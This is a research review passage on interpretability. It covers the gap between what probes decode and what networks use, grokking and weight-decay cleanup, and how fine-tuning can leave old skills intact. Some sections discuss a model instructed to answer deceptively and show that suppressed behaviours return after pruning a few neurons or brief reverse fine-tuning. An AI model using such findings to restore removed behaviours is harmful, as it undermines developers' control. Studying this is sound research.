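Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each class of image, they divided a layer's units into 16 equal groups by how strongly the units preferred that class and how active they were on average. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. They also set each group to zero and counted how many places the right answer fell in the network's ranking.

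Probes were most accurate on units with strong preferences, whether for the class or for other classes. Ablation did the most damage when the removed units both preferred the class and were highly active. In one AlexNet layer, removing this group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the ranking of classes. Removing units that strongly preferred other classes had no effect on recognising the class, though probes on them were accurate. The units that probes could decode therefore only partly overlapped with those the network used to recognise the class. Selective units mattered mainly when they were also very active, which may explain why selectivity alone was a poor predictor of a unit's importance in Morcos and colleagues' deletion experiments.

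Some of this mismatch comes from the choice of ablation. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage on images of the class itself. Units that prefer other classes are relatively inactive on those images, so setting them to zero changes little. The network may still depend on these units staying inactive, because activating them could push the answer towards another class. Forcing them to a high value would test this.

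Conversely, a network can depend on information that is hard to see in its activations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to output both an easy linear feature and a hard nonlinear one perfectly. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. This gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and teaching it the hard one first narrowed the gap.

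Analyses that keep only the directions with the most variance can discard information that the network needs. For example, the count of redundant units in *Frivolous Units* ignores the last 5% of a layer's variance, which could include such information.

### Features that describe the input but do not steer the output

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder feature by the text that activates it. They may then amplify the feature to steer the model towards the topic of that text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether features that activate on a topic also steer the model towards it, using 100 random features from each layer of the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

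Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix identifies the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token on the list. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse.

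One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the topic. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affects the next word, which the output score does not measure, so it is not idle.

Choosing features by their effects improves steering. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but they are comparing their results with lower scores from an earlier study.

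In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. The model was told to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only on the probe list changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed about 1%.

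Choosing the features on one half of the statements and testing them on the other gave a smaller difference, 12.2% compared with 8.5%. The probe ranking also does not account for how active a feature is, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. When the selection took activity into account, removing the features changed 17.6% of the answers. The probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, although some of the features that the probe reads do affect the model's answers.

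The gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses varies between models. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could recover relations between broader and narrower concepts in all four models tested. The directions they found controlled the predictions of two Llama models fairly well, but often had only a weak effect on those of Qwen3 14B.

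Successful steering does not prove that a model uses a feature either. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) points out that steering can push activations far outside their natural range, which can cause the pernicious divergence that Grant and colleagues describe.

### Unused here, or unused everywhere?

A model trained on all kinds of text may encode a property because it is useful for other inputs, for other words in the same text or in other layers. This objection is much stronger for language models than for the experiments with fixed labels, where it has little force because Hermann and Lampinen's networks never had a task that required the irrelevant features.

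In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace where such features come from. They call a feature useless at a position if the best possible prediction of the next token does not require it. Training can still produce the feature there in two ways. In *pre-caching*, attention carries it to a later position, where it improves a prediction. In *circuit sharing*, the feature is useful at other positions, and the model computes it everywhere because every position uses the same weights.

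In one toy task, each sequence began with random tokens and continued with whichever token had been most frequent among them. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far does not help predict the next token, but probes could still decode it. Rofin and colleagues then blocked pre-caching by stopping gradients from later positions, and blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two parts. The probes did worst when both were blocked.

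They also studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. It represents the whole board, including squares that do not affect which moves are legal next, though it represents those squares less well. They estimated how much each source of gradient had contributed to representing those squares during training, and found that this apparently useless information was there mainly because it was useful for predicting other moves. The contribution from predicting the immediate next move was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while pre-caching contributed between 0.55 and 3.05 and circuit sharing between 2.93 and 9.91.

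Circuit sharing may also explain a result from image models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in a picture and outputs its answer from one special token. In the final layers, probes could decode the total from the tokens for individual objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the answer, although probes decoded the total from them poorly. The object tokens pass through the same weights as the answer token, so in the final layers they may hold the total as a by-product, when the answer no longer depends on them.

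Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for signs of use across general text in two Pythia models. They took the directions that a probe uses to read a concept and measured how much of the loss gradient lies along them. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the activations, and the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one in a $d$-dimensional stream, their score is

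$$\log_2\frac{\sum\|U^{\top}g\|^2/\sum\|g\|^2}{k/d}.$$

Ten random directions out of 1,000 would contain about 1% of the squared gradient. If a probe's ten directions contain 4%, the score is 2. To remove the effect of memorised words, Wang and colleagues subtracted the score of a probe trained on a control task.

In the larger model, 90% of the differences across 12 concepts and all layers were positive from training step 64 onwards. Most of the probes' directions therefore cannot lie entirely in a null space, where the gradient would be zero. But a nonzero gradient shows only that moving the activations would change the loss. Dormant directions can also have nonzero gradients, and the model may use the probes' directions for something other than the concept. The score for parts of speech peaked within roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps and then declined, but it stayed positive and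 probes could still decode parts of speech.

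## Structure left over from earlier stages of training

A part of a network that is useful early in training can become unnecessary later because the network learns a better method or the task changes. The old part may then disappear, or stay in the weights with little or no effect on the output. Small experiments have produced both outcomes.

### A network that clears out memorised answers

Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones, which researchers call *grokking*. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens inside such a network, a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

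The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the test set was the rest. The optimizer was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one step. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%.

The rule it learned treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The network represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$, combines these into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit made of terms proportional to

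$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right answer. The network used five *key frequencies*.

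Memorised answers have no such regularity and should be spread over all frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues could measure the two methods separately. To compute the *restricted loss*, they deleted everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. This shows how well the general rule works by itself. To compute the *excluded loss*, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network can do without the rule.

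| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network comes to rely on the rule even for the pairs it has memorised, although its accuracy hardly changes. The memorised part still contributes to the logits and adds noise on new pairs, so test loss drops only when that part shrinks.

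Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of the memorised part to weight decay. The rule fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Once the network has learned the rule, the memorised part reduces the training loss very little, so its gradients no longer offset the decay. The noise on new pairs cannot cause the removal, because training never uses the test loss. At these settings an unused weight halves in about 690 steps, compared with 23,100 in the earlier language-model example, and it would shrink to about 1% of its size over the cleanup phase. The sum of squared weights did fall sharply in that phase.

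*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases in networks that learn other mathematical operations. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) generalises the explanation by proposing that weight decay favours whichever method achieves a given loss with less weight. A general rule needs the same weight however many examples there are, while memorisation needs more with each example, so weight decay should favour memorisation on a small enough dataset. Further training on such a dataset can make a network that has grokked lose its general rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts this reversal among the account's confirmed predictions. Decay therefore removes the structure that needs more weight, which is not necessarily the older one.

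The cleanup was incomplete. The final network's embedding, the matrix that turns input numbers into vectors, had sizeable components at six frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The sixth may be an idle remnant. Other leftovers were slightly harmful. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key-frequency components from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, from an already small $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$.

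### Grokking without weight decay

Without weight decay, the same network memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests the rule never formed. So this run can't show whether a superseded part would survive without decay, because nothing superseded the memorised answers.

When Nanda and colleagues used moderate dropout instead of weight decay, the networks still grokked, but their embeddings were much less concentrated on a few frequencies. On a scale where higher means more concentrated, the embeddings scored 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay. A network can apparently learn the rule without removing much of the structure left over from earlier training. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the dropout networks needed more training, and that dropout requires some redundancy anyway.

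Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that grokking usually fails without weight decay because of rounding error. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits without changing its answers. Eventually the right answer's logit is ahead by about 17. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-17}$ is too small to change a sum that is already 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero and the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit vanishes. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without regularisation, and their weights grew substantially in the process.

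In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) go further and say that their experiments refute the cleanup account. They used the same replacement for the softmax and trained networks to match the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked a similar task. These networks generalised without weight decay, while their weights grew. But the teacher's probabilities gave them information about the rule. Without a teacher or weight decay, networks did not grok within 15,000 steps, and weight decay improved generalisation even with a teacher.

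These results show that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights are necessary for a network to generalise. They are much weaker evidence about what happens to the memorised part, because test accuracy can be high either if that part is removed or if the general rule grows large enough to outweigh it. Measuring the size of the non-key components in a network that grokked without weight decay would help to distinguish these possibilities.

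Weight decay also seems unnecessary for keeping the rule once a network has learned it. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers to track how deeply brackets are nested, and no run grokked without decay. Xu then continued training from a network that had already grokked, with decay either left on or switched off. Accuracy ended at 98.2% with decay and 97.3% without it, while the length of the weight vector reached 15.3 with decay and 40.4 without it.

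When decay is present, theory supports its role in the cleanup. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that after a network has memorised its data, it approximately minimises the size of its weights while keeping the training loss at zero. Stronger decay also makes the network generalise sooner. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted results from 384 training configurations and found that the time to generalise is proportional to $\lambda^{-0.64}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so doubling $\lambda$ shortens that time by about 36%. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) predicts that doubling $\lambda$ halves the time, and that decay can be too strong for the network to fit its data at all.

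More weight decay or more training does not always produce a cleaner network. With a decay strength of 20, the networks in *To grok or not to grok* (2023) learned the rule and then lost it, as decay shrank all their weights until accuracy fell to chance. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy can also drop substantially if training continues long after grokking. Weight decay made this drop smaller in one of its two test networks.

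### Memorised answers that the network still needs

In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the rule gives the right answer for every training pair. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made memorisation necessary by replacing some training labels with random wrong answers. They trained two-layer networks on the same kind of addition for 200,000 epochs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, which was enough to halve an unused weight about 29 times.

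The wide networks learned the rule but also kept the wrong answers they had memorised. To separate the two, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's outgoing weights and the same frequency in its incoming weights. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network was nearly perfect on new pairs, although the full network's answers were badly corrupted. The discarded frequencies could still mostly reproduce the wrong labels.

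Memorisation survived because it lowered the training loss, even though it harmed performance on new pairs. Stronger weight decay could outweigh this benefit. As Liu and Lu increased it, networks needed more neurons to fit the wrong labels.

Sorting whole neurons into a "rule" group and a "memory" group helped much less than filtering frequencies, because most neurons were involved in both. A search for leftover *units* would therefore have found little in these networks.

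### An old skill beneath a small change

Developers often fine-tune a model to stop it from doing something it learned earlier. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested whether this removes the old skill. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Symbols at the start of each string specified the task, such as counting how often *a* appears. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count only *b*, with learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than the pretraining average.

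In the most revealing version, the model had hardly ever counted *b* in pretraining. Each fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could count *a* and add one as a shortcut. Its accuracy at reporting the number of *a*s soon fell sharply.

Jain and colleagues then pruned the neurons whose removal should most improve counting *a*, which they estimated using the gradient times the weight, the first-order term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped from their expansion. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call a small, localised change made by fine-tuning a *wrapper*. Although they used examples of the old task to choose the neurons, deleting so few could hardly have built a counting skill from nothing.

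Linear probes gave similar evidence. In most of the fine-tuned models, they could read the number of *a*s from the residual stream at each layer about as well as in the original model. They did worse only when the model had rarely counted *b* in pretraining and was fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

The old skill also came back quickly with retraining, and Jain and colleagues call this retraining *reverse fine-tuning*. Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining counted *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted *b* took about 3,000. For comparison, a model that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a* perfectly, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Since 3,000 steps is only modestly fewer than 4,500, the pruning result is stronger evidence of retention than the speed of relearning for models that had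 rarely counted *b*.

However, the old skill was probably not idle in the shortcut experiment, since a model that counts *a* and adds one is still using it. A better candidate for idle structure is in a transformer whose weights Jain and colleagues compiled from a program for counting *a*. After fine-tuning to count *b* at a low learning rate, the model still attended to *a*, even without the shortcut. At a higher learning rate, the attention pattern changed only when there was no shortcut.

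Whether the old skill looks idle can also depend on the prompt. In another experiment, three symbols meant "count", and two of them had appeared only with *a*. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model to count *b* using the third symbol. The model then failed to count *a*s when prompted with that symbol, but it counted them perfectly when prompted with either of the other two, provided that it had counted *b* often enough in pretraining. Tests that used only the third symbol would have missed the intact skill.

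Jain and colleagues also trained models to write short children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After one method of fine-tuning, a model produced twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model trained without twists. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, the first model produced twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Two other methods removed the behaviour less thoroughly, leaving twists in 31% and 44% of stories before any reverse fine-tuning.

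Researchers have reported similar retention after preference training, which adjusts a model according to judgements of its answers.

A single neuron's gradients suggest why fine-tuning can leave an old skill in place. If the neuron's contribution has become harmful, gradient descent pushes its outgoing weights towards zero. This also shrinks the gradients on its incoming weights, so the neuron keeps computing what it did before. Retraining then only has to restore the outgoing weights. A real wrapper may work differently, but the same logic applies whenever a later part of the network blocks an earlier one.

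### Networks that behave alike but differ inside

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, September 2026) tested whether a shared final stage of training erases the effects of different earlier stages. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small image networks on handwritten digits. Each pair started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order, for 10,000 updates.

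A pair counted as matched if both networks reached 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard. Mutlu compared the networks' internal activations using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between images in one layer match those in another. CKA equals 1 for a perfect match and does not change if a layer's activations are rotated. The difference score was one minus the average CKA of two layers.

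| Experiment | Pairs | Difference score | Images on which the two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the accuracies first matched | 16 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits, when matched | 5 | 0.162 | 3.2% |

The longer run makes about 128 passes through the shared data, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking. It was higher than the 0.153 measured for the same five pairs at 10,000 updates, but Mutlu does not claim that it grows, because there are so few pairs. In the third experiment, one early stage used upright digits and the other used rotated ones, so both stages contained all ten labels. The effect therefore does not depend on learning different digits first.

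Mutlu showed that the remaining structure was different but did not show that it was idle. CKA compares activations and doesn't measure whether later layers use them, and Mutlu did not ablate anything. Because the paired networks gave different answers on about 3% of images, some of their internal differences must have affected the output. New linear classifiers trained on a hidden layer did almost equally well for both histories with 500 examples per digit. With 50 per digit, one history had an advantage of about 0.6 percentage points.

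It is also unclear how much of the difference is specific to the early tasks. Mutlu did not include pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence. The networks in such pairs might also differ, so the score could partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

Inactive neurons may contribute to the persistence, since a ReLU neuron that dies in an early stage can stop learning for the rest of training. Mutlu tested this with LeakyReLU, which passes a small gradient even when a neuron is off. After 50,000 updates, the average difference was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU at the same learning rate. The difference was smaller with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but the result was not statistically significant, and LeakyReLU also changes how the whole network trains.

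### Decay, time and usefulness

We can compare how much decay the four main experiments applied by using $D$, the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. An unused weight keeps a fraction $e^{-D}$ of its size:

| Old structure | $D$ | Did it still lower the training loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums, correct labels | 4.6 during cleanup | Very little | Mostly removed |
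| Memorised sums, many wrong labels | 20 | Yes | Kept |
| Counting *a*, after fine-tuning | At most 0.01, if $\lambda=0.1$ | Yes with the shortcut, otherwise probably not | Mostly kept |
| Effects of early task order | 0 | Unknown | Representations still differ |

The first two rows suggest that decay removes old structure only when that structure no longer helps the network fit the training data. Liu and Lu's networks went through much more decay than Nanda and colleagues' network in its cleanup phase, yet they kept their memorised answers. Memorisation harmed performance on new pairs in both experiments, so this harm does not explain the different outcomes.

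The length of training matters mainly through its effect on $D$. Mutlu's networks trained for 50,000 shared updates with no weight decay. They already fitted the data well, so the loss gradients were also small, and little pushed the two networks towards the same representation. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, even a decay strength of 0.1 would have shrunk an unused weight by at most 1%.

These experiments also differ in architecture, task and optimizer, so the comparison cannot isolate any one factor. But how much weight decay shrinks unused weights during fine-tuning does not depend on the task. Developers usually fine-tune language models for relatively few steps at low learning rates, so weight decay can do very little to remove a skill that the model no longer uses. The loss gradient would have to remove it, and may only block the skill's path to the output.
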